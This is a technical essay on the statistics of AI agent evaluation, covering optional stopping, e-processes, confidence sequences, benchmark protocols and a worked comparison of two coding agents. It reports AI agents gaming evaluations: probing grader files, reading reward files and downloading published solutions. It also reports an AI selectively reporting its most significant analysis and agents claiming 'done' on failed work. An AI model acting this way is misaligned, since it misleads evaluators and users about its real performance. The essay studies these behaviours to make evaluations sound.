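A researcher who stops at p < 0.05 and an agent that stops when its tests pass are both selecting on a favourable result, and both can do so without bad intentions. While analysing the immigration data for Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna described trying further outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but then reported the outcome with the clearest estimate. In replays, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the p-value was at least as low as the one it had reported.

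The arithmetic is also similar, because a significance threshold of 0.05 works like a visible check that passes 5% of bad work. When there is no effect to find, every pass is a false positive, whichever version of the analysis produced it.

A researcher who p-hacks uses the same p-value to decide when to stop and to report the result, so selecting on it biases the published result directly. A benchmark can instead keep its official grader hidden, so a coding agent that stops when its own tests pass is still graded on tests it has never seen. The closest equivalent in research is to run the chosen analysis on new data. When Gunsilius and colleagues did this in the simulations without an effect, the agents' programs reported significance only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The individual analyses were therefore sound, and selection had produced nearly all the false positives.

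Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same health survey and opposite goals. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (p = 0.0006), and the other found no association (p = 0.855). Further analysis of the same data can't settle which is right. Fa and Culjak argue that software is different because each round of testing eliminates wrong programs, so continued work brings the agent closer to a correct one. Good tests do this, but coding agents also submit wrong patches that passed their tests, so the contrast is weaker than Fa and Culjak suggest.

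Most benchmark scores estimate an agent's success rate rather than test the null hypothesis that it is zero, so the main concern is how many points the score is off by. A corrected p-value doesn't measure that error. Medical trials that stop early are a better comparison in this respect, because they can overstate a real benefit.

A benchmark becomes a significance test when evaluators use it to ask whether one agent is better than another. Suppose they run two equally good agents on up to five equal batches of tasks, test the difference after each batch, and stop if it is significant. They will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time, as in the calculation by Armitage and colleagues, even if the grader is perfect and neither agent has any control over when its episodes end.

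## Statistics that stay valid whenever one stops

Evaluators who plan in advance when to check the data can keep the false-positive rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold, but they do not always follow the plan. They may run out of money early, or run another hundred episodes because the result is nearly clear. Anytime-valid statistics are methods whose error rates hold no matter how the evaluator decides when to stop. These methods measure evidence as winnings from a bet.

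### Betting against a success rate

Suppose a buyer will accept an agent only if it succeeds on more than half of its tasks. The evaluator draws tasks at random and starts with an imaginary $1, which they bet against the null hypothesis that the success rate is at most 50%. Each success multiplies the money by 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. After $S$ successes in $n$ episodes, the evaluator's wealth is

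$$E_n = 1.4^{S}\times 0.6^{\,n-S}.$$

If the agent's chance of success is exactly 50%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and the wealth is a martingale. If the chance is lower, the evaluator loses money on average. Large gains are therefore unlikely if the null hypothesis is true. In a test at the 5% level, the evaluator rejects it once the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

After 20 episodes, 16 successes give a wealth of about 28, which is above the threshold of 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis. Fifteen successes give only about 12, but the evaluator can keep going, and two more successes in a row would raise the wealth to about 24. Continuing like this would raise the false-positive rate of an ordinary test, but here the rate stays at 5% or less. The evaluator can also stop sooner, since nine successes in a row from the start are enough to reject. The rejection still stands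 if later failures bring the wealth back below 20.

This running wealth is an e-process, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues define in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, an e-process can be the smallest wealth from a set of simultaneous bets, one against each possibility. The example needs only one bet, because success rates below 50% make that bet worse for the evaluator.

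The multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 are the ratios 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, so the wealth is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the results would be at a success rate of 70% than at 50%. If the true rate is 70%, no other bet makes the logarithm of the wealth grow faster on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 36 episodes. If the true rate is 60%, the same bet is too large, and the wealth tends to drift slowly downwards even though the null hypothesis is false. At that rate, multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would bring the wealth to 20 after about 150 episodes. A badly chosen bet uses more episodes than necessary but does not raise the false-positive rate.

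The same bet can compare two agents. The evaluator runs both on the same randomly drawn tasks and ignores the tasks on which both succeed or both fail. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to win any remaining task by being the one that succeeds. If agent A wins 16 of the first 20 such tasks, the wealth is again about 28, and the evaluator can declare A better. To allow for either agent being better, the evaluator can bet 50 cents on each and stop when the combined wealth reaches 20.

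### Why the wealth rarely reaches 20

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the key result in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any error rate $\alpha$,

$$P\left(E_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

Ville's inequality follows from the optional stopping theorem. Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, or after 1,000 episodes if it never does. Because this stopping time has a fixed upper limit, the theorem implies that the expected wealth at the stop is at most 1. Let $q$ be the chance that the wealth reaches 20 within those 1,000 episodes. The wealth is never negative, so its expected value at the stop is at least $20q$. Therefore $20q \le 1$, and $q$ is at most 5%. The same argument works for any limit on the number of episodes, so the bound holds even with no limit.

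The inequality holds even when nobody could have specified the reason for stopping in advance. A false rejection requires the wealth to reach 20 at some point, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the evaluation lasts. The true error rate is usually a little lower because the wealth tends to jump past 20 rather than land exactly on it.

### From a test to an interval

Most evaluators want to estimate a success rate, which they can do with a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate in 95% of evaluations when the sample size is fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every episode, and in at least 95% of evaluations all of those intervals contain the true rate.

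To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator places a separate bet against each possible success rate $m$ and keeps every rate for which the wealth from that bet has stayed below 20. The bet against the true rate is fair, so by Ville's inequality the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever ruling that rate out.

Each bet needs a size and a direction. A simple solution is to divide the initial $1 evenly among all possible alternatives $q$ between 0 and 1, which gives

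$$W_n(m)=\frac{\int_0^1 q^{S}(1-q)^{n-S}\,dq}{m^{S}(1-m)^{n-S}}.$$

The table compares the resulting confidence sequence with an ordinary interval for an agent that succeeds in 70% of its episodes.

| Episodes | Successes | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 37% to 92% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 54% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% | 65% to 75% |

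Allowing the evaluator to stop at any time widens the interval, here by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. This confidence sequence needs about 300 episodes to become as narrow as the ordinary interval is at 100. In the first example, the freedom to stop similarly means that stronger evidence is needed. If the evaluator had planned a single test after exactly 20 episodes, 15 successes would have been enough to reject the null hypothesis.

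Better bets can reduce this disadvantage but cannot remove it. An ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average repeatedly strays slightly further than that from the true value, so someone who watches an ordinary interval for long enough will eventually see it exclude that value. The intervals in a confidence sequence therefore have to shrink a little more slowly. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences that shrink at nearly the fastest possible rate, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution such as the normal.

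The ideas are older than their use in AI. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, but his tests required a stopping rule set in advance. Herbert Robbins and his collaborators introduced confidence sequences in the 1960s. The approach remained a niche until about 2017, when statisticians found general ways to handle null hypotheses that cover many possibilities. Ramdas and colleagues credit Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen with one of these methods and with a criterion for choosing the fastest-growing bet. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) extended the betting method to any measurement with known upper and lower limits, including partial-credit scores as well as passes and failures.

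### Evaluations that stop at a target precision

*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to benchmarks where checking answers is expensive, for example because a person has to judge each one. A smaller model first predicts the result for every item. The evaluator then checks items one at a time, favoring those whose prediction seems likely to be wrong. Because this selection is uneven, the method weights each correction according to the item's chance of selection. It stops when the 95% interval is no more than five points wide.

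The table shows the median number of answers the evaluator had to check. The middle column is for a version of the method that selects items at random and uses no predictions.

| Dataset | Standard e-process | Simplified version | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

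The full method checked 54% to 62% fewer answers than the standard e-process, and most of that reduction remained without the predictions. Both methods are anytime-valid, however. An evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance could get an ordinary interval no wider than five points by checking about 1,540 randomly chosen answers. On these datasets, being able to stop at any time therefore still requires two to four times as many checks as a fixed-size sample.

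The method also saves less on agents than these figures suggest. It selects items using the tested model's outputs on the whole pool, so the model has to attempt every item first, and for an agent, running those episodes may be the expensive part.

*CELEUS* also tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that repeatedly updates its interval. In simulations, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the advertised 5%, while the e-process methods missed it 2% to 3% of the time. Cer-Eval uses the same data to divide the items into groups and to calculate the interval, and its guarantee does not account for this reuse.

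Optional stopping can still bias the single estimate that *CELEUS* reports alongside the interval, so an evaluator who stops early should publish the interval as well as the estimate.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also try to run the model less. They use earlier models' records on the same questions to predict which ones the new model will answer correctly, then ask the questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest. Poor predictions slow the narrowing but do not invalidate the result.

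No method of choosing questions was consistently best on the synthetic datasets, and choosing at random was often competitive. One reason is that rarely chosen questions need very large weights. The evaluator must then keep every bet small to prevent the wealth from falling below zero, so evidence accumulates slowly.

Some evaluations are slow because luck hides differences in skill. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) studied poker, where one hand is weak evidence of a player's ability. Their method subtracts from each result an estimate of how much the cards and the agent's own random choices affected it. The estimate can improve during the evaluation, but it may use only earlier hands, because the corrections might no longer average out to zero if a hand could influence its own correction.

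The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 on 71,439 hands played by 15 agent configurations. Without it, the median configuration needed 74 times as many hands for an estimate within one big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand.

That large saving comes from an asymptotic confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced this type of sequence. In resampling tests on the same poker data, the asymptotic sequence gave false positives 12.4% of the time after the luck correction, although its nominal rate was 5%. In a smaller poker game, where the team could calculate the true answer, it missed that answer in only 2.25% of runs.

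With an exact confidence sequence, the uncorrected results needed only 1.37 times as many hands, so the correction saved little. The exact method has to allow for the largest possible payoff, which Li and colleagues set at 200 big blinds. If $B$ is that limit, the interval after $t$ hands extends at least

$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t}$$

on either side of the estimate. It cannot narrow to one big blind before about 2,950 hands, even if every hand gives the same result. This problem is much smaller for success rates, because a grade can only be 0 or 1. The same formula then requires about 300 episodes for a precision of 2.5 points, and sampling error usually requires more than that anyway.

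Li and colleagues also simulated a leaderboard where evaluators monitored an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, 61% of the entries were false positives. Recalculating the results with a confidence sequence at the same stopping points eliminated nearly all of these false positives.

### Halting an episode before it ends

An evaluator can also use a sequential test to decide whether to let an agent finish an episode. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores the agent's progress after each step. The null hypothesis is that the episode will end in success. After each step, the method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing episode than in a successful one, and raises an alarm if this ratio gets too high.

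If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold. But the team has to estimate the ratio from a few hundred earlier episodes, and estimation errors can break the inequality's guarantee. The team therefore records how high the ratio climbed in each of a separate group of successful episodes, and uses those peaks to set the threshold. This controls the share of successful episodes that the method wrongly stops, if new episodes resemble the earlier ones.

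On HotpotQA, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing episodes and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Direct use of the verifier's scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. A variant that used Ville's inequality without the extra calibration also caught 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 41%, just over the limit.

Stopping episodes that a monitor flags changes the success rate. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, one monitor setting reduced token use to 84% of the original and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The deployed system's success rate is 49% if it will use the same monitor, but if the monitor is only there to save tokens during evaluation, the published rate is eight points too low.

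*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids that loss by recording a predicted grade for each episode it stops. The software learns from other agents' episodes on the same benchmark, then stops a new agent's episode once it can predict success or failure with high confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of episodes and predicted the right outcome in 95% of those. This removed 26% of the steps and changed agents' success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

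These figures describe past accuracy and do not bound the error for a new agent. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues tested agents whose scaffolds the software had not seen. At their recommended setting for that test, only 69% of the episodes it predicted would succeed did so. In another test on the same benchmark, early stopping lowered one agent's success rate by 4.6 points. The method also reduces the graded fraction, to about 65% on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping early can also hide a failure if the agent would later have broken a correct fix, as some of Cim and colleagues' agents did.

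### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians think that the stopping rule should not affect the conclusion. Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 episodes and fails the last one. One evaluator had planned to run 20 episodes, and another to stop at the fourth failure. For a success rate $p$, the probability of the observed sequence is $p^{16}(1-p)^4$ under both plans. A Bayesian multiplies this by a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed beforehand, so two evaluators with the same prior reach the same conclusion. If both began by treating all rates as equally plausible, both now give a 99.6% probability that the rate is above 50%.

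The two plans give different ordinary p-values for the same 20 episodes. For the null hypothesis that the success rate is at most 50%, the first evaluator gets 0.006 and the second gets 0.002. They differ because a p-value depends on results that could have occurred but did not. It seems strange that an evaluator's private intentions should change what the episodes mean.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported the Bayesian view with simulations in 2014. He generated data from two hypotheses and collected observations until the odds favoured one by at least 10 to 1 or he had 25 observations. The stated odds were accurate even with optional stopping. When they were 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis had produced the data about ten times as often as the other.

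In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) accept this result but point out that Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. That is a fair test if the prior expresses what the researcher believes, but most researchers use a default prior chosen for convenience. For a crop that normally grows two metres tall, one popular default gives more than a one-in-twenty chance that a new fertiliser will add at least six metres.

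De Heide and Grünwald therefore repeated the simulation with a fixed, realistic effect. The stated odds were slightly off at a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping. In experiments that stopped early, the evidence looked stronger than it was.

Some default priors also depend on the stopping rule. For example, the Jeffreys prior for a success rate takes one form if the researcher fixes the number of trials and another if they continue until a set number of successes. A researcher who uses it cannot claim that the stopping rule is irrelevant.

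The two schools agree more than this dispute suggests. For a null hypothesis that specifies a single success rate, a Bayes factor (the Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another) is also an e-process if its prior is fixed in advance. The formula for $W_n(m)$ above is a Bayes factor with a prior under which all success rates are equally plausible. Its 5% error rate holds even if nobody believes that prior. When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, a Bayes factor is generally not an e-process.

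Pilditch justifies *Knowing When to Stop*, the UK AI Security Institute's stopping method, on the ground that Bayesian conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule. The software stops when its Bayesian interval is narrow enough, which guarantees precision but not that the interval contains the true rate. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited sample size. The simple argument for ignoring the stopping rule also does not fully cover the model for individual test items, because that model's prior depends on the data.

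The main evidence for the method is that scores from its shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by an average of 0.6 points out of 100, and by at most 2.2, across the nine validation settings. This may be enough for an evaluator who wants to save money on a run whose planned size was already generous. A confidence sequence would be more useful to a regulator who has to decide whether an agent's success rate is above a legal limit.

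### What the guarantee assumes

Anytime-valid methods protect against an evaluator who chooses when to stop collecting episodes, but they do not correct the results of those episodes. The bet at the start of this section works only if, under the null hypothesis, the next recorded result has at most a 50% chance of being a success, whatever has happened before.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40%, so the null hypothesis is true and the chance of rejecting it should be at most 5%. The table shows four ways that chance can exceed 5%. The last column gives how many episodes the wealth takes to reach 20 at its average growth rate.

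| What happens | Assumption it breaks | Recorded success rate | Episodes to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader passes half of all failures | Recorded successes are real | 70% | 36 |
| The agent gets up to three attempts, and the log keeps only the best | Each result comes from one attempt | 78% | 20 |
| The evaluator discards 40% of episodes, all of them failures | Every episode enters the record | 67% | 55 |
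| The agent attempts only the easier half of the tasks | The evaluator controls which tasks enter the sample | 70% | 36 |

In the last row, the agent succeeds on 70% of the easier tasks and 10% of the harder ones. In all four cases the wealth grows steadily, so an evaluator who continues long enough is certain to reject a true hypothesis.

A false grade changes what the evaluator is measuring. The test correctly shows that the grader passes more than half of the agent's work, but the buyer wanted to know how much of that work succeeds. With hidden retries, the test is valid for pass@3 rather than pass@1. If the true pass@1 is 40%, a confidence sequence would narrow around the pass@3 rate of 78% and eventually rule out 40%.

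The guarantee breaks when failed episodes are more likely to be discarded than successful ones, because the evaluator then cancels some losing bets after seeing the outcome. Li and colleagues' method similarly requires that the decision to correct for luck at any point in a hand come before the outcome at that point.

An evaluator may favour some tasks over others, as in *CELEUS*, because they know each task's chance of selection and can adjust for it. When the agent chooses the tasks, nobody knows those chances. The order of the tasks also matters. An agent that always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the rest has a success rate of exactly 50%, but if the tasks it solves come first, the wealth passes 20 on the ninth task. Inspect can shuffle the tasks, but Pilditch notes that it doesn't by default.

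The 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately. If an evaluator monitors ten agents and announces whichever first reaches a wealth of 20, the chance of a false announcement can far exceed 5%. Raising the threshold to 200 for each agent keeps the overall rate to at most 5%.

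## Evaluation designs that resist the inflation

An evaluator can let an agent decide when to stop and still get an accurate success rate, as long as the agent's choice affects neither which episodes count nor how the grader judges them. Three projects from 2026 have published rules that come close to meeting this condition. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 24 invented office, travel and programming tasks. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 12 tasks in operating computer systems, such as recovering a database cluster. *ThunderSync* is a method for training agents that comes with a detailed evaluation protocol.

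### Before the first episode

The evaluator starts by writing down which measure to report, because the same episodes can produce several different scores. In InfraBench, each agent had three attempts at every task and could earn partial credit. The leading agent, Claude Code running the model Fable 5, earned 89.2% of the available credit on average. It completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly and 83.3% of the tasks perfectly at least once. An evaluator who chooses one of these measures in advance can't pick the most flattering one later, though the chosen measure may still be the wrong one for the people who will use the agent.

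The next step is to fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the budget before the formal runs begin. AGIBenchmark allows each episode 48 model requests, 64 tool calls and 98,304 tokens of output. The team based the time limits on the slowest model, so that faster hardware would rarely change a score. The software will not start a formal run if the code differs from the frozen version. Shortly before the freeze, the team raised two output limits because the old ones had cut off successful work in trial episodes on separate tasks. If the team had raised them after seeing the formal scores, those scores could have influenced the choice of budget.

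Fixing these choices removes the evaluator's own optional stopping and gives every agent the same tasks, but the budget can still be too small. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, fixed budgets can systematically underestimate frontier agents, especially newer ones. If many episodes end at the limit, the score is a poor guide to what the agent could do with more time.

### Grading the work and the report

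The official grader should run on the final state of every episode, whatever the agent says about it. In InfraBench, an agent typically has 30 minutes. The software then freezes the environment and runs the grader, even if the agent timed out or crashed. An agent that has cut off the network loses marks for every check that fails as a result. An attempt scores zero if the damage prevents the grader from running or if the attempt is missing from the record.

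This rule prevents the kind of error that lowered the score of HAL's Generalist scaffold by 13 points, and an agent gains nothing under it by quitting before a bad grade. Although a zero for a missing attempt can't inflate a score, it can lower one unfairly if the evaluator's equipment was at fault, so the number of such zeros should be reported with the score.

Grading every episode doesn't help if the grader checks too little. Agents in InfraBench passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a service worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards, although the cleanup checks all came from two tasks. Gao and colleagues found that agents often stopped once the system looked healthy. A grader that checked only whether the service worked again would have given full credit for unfinished work.

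Agents may also look for the grader. A review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged 27 as risky, and 22 of those probed the evaluation's files. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its rewards, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues kept the affected scores and disclosed the behaviour. Logs were available for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, so the review may have missed other cases.

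The agent's report needs a separate score, for the same reason that VIGIL has two scores. AGIBenchmark marks each episode on whether the agent reached the goal, whether it broke a rule on the way, and whether evidence supports its report. A code repair that passes the hidden tests meets the goal, but it fails on evidence if the agent never tested the final version. Because the marks are separate, the success rate doesn't depend on whether the agent sends a confident message or none at all.

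Reports are harder to grade than results. A second, separately written scorer reproduced every verdict on the goal across all 1,080 episodes, but the team revised three verdicts about evidence after checking the verdicts against the written task rules.

### One stop reason, and few reruns

AGIBenchmark assigns exactly one stop reason to each episode, by a fixed rule. The agent may have called the finish command, replied without taking an action, sent a command that the software couldn't read, repeated itself until the software intervened, or reached one of several limits. Every episode counts, and the grader judges it by its final state. Readers can see how often an agent gave up and how often the budget stopped it, and nobody can exclude episodes that ended a certain way without readers noticing. The stop reason shows what ended the episode, but not why the agent failed.

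Four other stop reasons cover infrastructure faults, such as server errors. These episodes get one rerun with the same random seed, and the team keeps both records. *ThunderSync* also permits reruns only after infrastructure faults, with the same task, model version and seed, and keeps a record of every retry. If a task remains unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete and the denominator stays the same. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets count as failures.

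InfraBench instead bases retries on when a failure happens. The evaluators repeat an attempt if setup fails before the agent starts work, but not if something breaks afterwards, so an agent can't get a retry by breaking its environment. This is harsh on an agent whose server fails halfway through, but nobody has to decide who caused the failure. A rule based on causes depends on getting that decision right. AGIBenchmark, for example, classes an episode as an infrastructure fault if the software had to kill it at the time limit and no gradable state remained, so an agent that hung its own environment might get a retry.

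Rerunning an episode with the same seed does not reproduce it exactly, so the agent gets another chance to succeed. But reruns can't raise the success rate by more than the share of episodes rerun, so publishing that share lets readers calculate the maximum possible inflation from reruns.

### What benchmark papers disclose

An evaluator should also publish the number of attempts, the cost and the graded fraction. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how much of this kind of information well-known papers contain. They covered eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which ask for a single answer or piece of code, and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five topics.

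| Topic | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of passes | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures counted by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents or identified the exact software environment. Only *AgentBench* gave a full count of failures by cause. Without the scaffold topic, which applies only to agents, the agent average would be 0.36, so the gap comes from the other topics. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the scaffold topic pulls the average down.

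The audit was a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and some scores were borderline. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that use them may disclose more. The audit found omissions but no false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that evaluation software write the record automatically. Masters and colleagues reached a similar view of the code, where they found seven ways of silently discarding results, including denominators that count only the episodes that remained.

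A full record also allows others to check a claim without running anything, as Li and colleagues did with their simulated leaderboard.

Disclosure makes an inflated score easier to detect, but it doesn't correct the score.

### Two baselines

A do-nothing baseline shows how much credit an agent can earn without doing the task. An empty agent, for example, passed 38% of τ-bench airline tasks. In AGIBenchmark, an agent that calls the finish command at once completes no task. The benchmark's developers also wrote 147 deliberately wrong solutions, including one for each task that relies on outdated information, and confirmed that each failed the check it was meant to fail. *ThunderSync* similarly keeps a task in one of its training sets only if the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. These checks can't detect shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

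A baseline that simply retries, as in the VRL-Bench experiments, separates the benefit of a method from that of extra attempts. Methods that use the same number of attempts can still differ greatly in cost, so the comparison needs to report both attempts and cost.

### How much identical runs differ

Even with all these rules in place, an agent's score changes from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 episodes in total. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.) Within each configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

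Scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to 0, even though that setting should make a model's output repeatable. Small rounding differences can change one word, and the runs then diverge, usually within the first 1% of the episode. In one pair of runs, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder, and only the one that searched the folder fixed the bug.

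The scores in a typical configuration had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each run once, they will therefore differ by two points or more about a third of the time. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points with 80% power at the 5% level, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The table gives the results for the smallest, median and largest values of $\sigma$ in the study.

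| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Other benchmarks show similar noise. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. For a task with success chance $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a single run. If two runs disagree on a share $d$ of tasks and tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a score on $N$ tasks is therefore $\sqrt{d/(2N)}$. With 500 tasks and 11.5% disagreement, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, within the range Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

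Some tasks contribute more of the noise than others. In five identical runs of *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, 15 of 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Evaluators could save money by repeating only the uncertain ones. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes an Inspect feature that can do this by skipping the remaining repeats of a task once its results look consistent.

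A simple version of that rule introduces a bias. Suppose the evaluator plans five runs of each task but skips the last three if the first two agree. For a task with a 70% chance of success, the average recorded rate is

$$0.49 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 0 + 0.42 \times \frac{1+3(0.7)}{5} = 75\%.$$

A task with a 30% chance of success would average 25%, so the rule raises the scores of agents that succeed on most tasks and lowers the scores of those that fail on most. Averaging only the first two runs, which always take place, removes the bias. Inspect's log lists every skipped run, so a reader can check for this problem.

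A fixed sample avoids these complications if the evaluator has the resources to run it. An evaluator who wants the option of finishing early can plan a few looks at the data. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends this for model evaluations, using a method by the statistician Stuart Pocock that spreads the permitted false-positive rate over the looks and modestly reduces statistical power. If the looks can't be scheduled in advance, an e-process is safer. AISI suggests testing its stopping software in "shadow mode", in which the full evaluation runs while the software records where it would have stopped.

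### A specimen comparison of two coding agents

Suppose a software company has to choose between coding agents A and B. Agent A's scaffold restarts from scratch whenever its own tests fail. The company writes the following protocol.

1. **Target quantity.** We want the chance that one episode ends with a patch that passes the hidden tests. The agent may stop at any time, and it knows its limits of 100 model requests and two hours. Restarts within those limits are part of the product.
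2. **Tasks and episodes.** We draw 200 tasks at random from our closed bug reports. Each agent gets three episodes per task, each with a fresh copy of the code.
3. **Grading.** However an episode ends, our software copies the patch to a separate machine and runs the hidden tests there.
4. **Report.** The agent should end by filing "done" or "not done". We compare this with the grade but never use it as the grade.
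5. **Stop reason.** The software records one reason for each episode.
6. **Reruns.** We rerun an episode once, and only if our servers or the model's provider failed. If it fails again, it stays in the denominator as ungraded and counts as a failure in the headline rate.
7. **Baselines.** We run an agent that submits an empty patch, and a version of B with A's restart rule.
8. **Analysis.** We calculate the difference between A and B on each task and a 95% interval for the average. Nobody sees the grades until all the episodes are over.
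9. **Publication.** We publish every stop reason, rerun, restart and cost, along with the graded fraction.

The invented results are as follows.

| How the episode ended | A: episodes | A: passed | B: episodes | B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed "done" | 500 | 330 | 380 | 285 |
| Filed "not done" | 20 | 0 | 120 | 15 |
| Budget ran out | 60 | 12 | 90 | 36 |
| Agent crashed | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
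| Ungraded after one rerun | 6 | Unknown | 6 | Unknown |
| Total | 600 | 342 | 600 | 336 |

Agent A succeeded in 57% of its episodes and B in 56%. Counting the same episodes in other ways would have produced very different results.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all episodes | 57% | 56% |
| Episodes filed as "done" | 83% | 63% |
| Success among episodes filed as "done" | 66% | 75% |
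| Tasks solved at least once in three episodes | 73% | 64% |
| Tasks solved in all three episodes | 40% | 49% |
| Cost per success | $2.11 | $1.43 |

Counting the agents' own claims would have given A a 20-point lead, while grading only the episodes marked "done" would have put B ahead by nine points. If the grader had ignored episodes that ran out of budget, B would have lost six points and A would have lost two.

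To judge the one-point difference, the company subtracts B's success rate from A's on each of the 200 tasks. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is $0.40/\sqrt{200}$, or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to +6.5. If the company ignored that both agents worked on the same tasks, the margin would widen from 5.5 points to 8.6.

That interval applies to all the bug reports from which the company drew its sample. If the company cared only about these 200 tasks, chance differences between repeated episodes would be the only source of error, and the margin would shrink to about 3.2 points. The run counts in Bjarnason and colleagues' table apply to this narrower case, where the benchmark's tasks are fixed. Across all the bug reports, this design can reliably detect only differences of at least about eight points. Detecting a two-point difference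 would take around 3,100 tasks.

Both agents have 99% of their episodes graded, so the ungraded episodes hardly matter here. Depending on how those episodes would have turned out, A's lead could range from zero to two points.

The empty-patch baseline solved nothing, so neither agent earned credit by default. With A's restart rule, B succeeded in 61% of its episodes, four points more than A. If the differences between tasks are as spread out as before, the interval for that lead runs from −1.5 to +9.5 points. There is therefore no evidence that A is better at fixing bugs, and its restarts may be inflating its score.

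The company can't tell which product solves more of its bugs, but it has two reasons to prefer B. Agent B filed "done" after 95 of its 258 graded failures (37%), compared with 170 of 252 (67%) for A, so it would leave fewer bad patches for someone to find. B also costs about a third less per success.

### The price of taking the decision away

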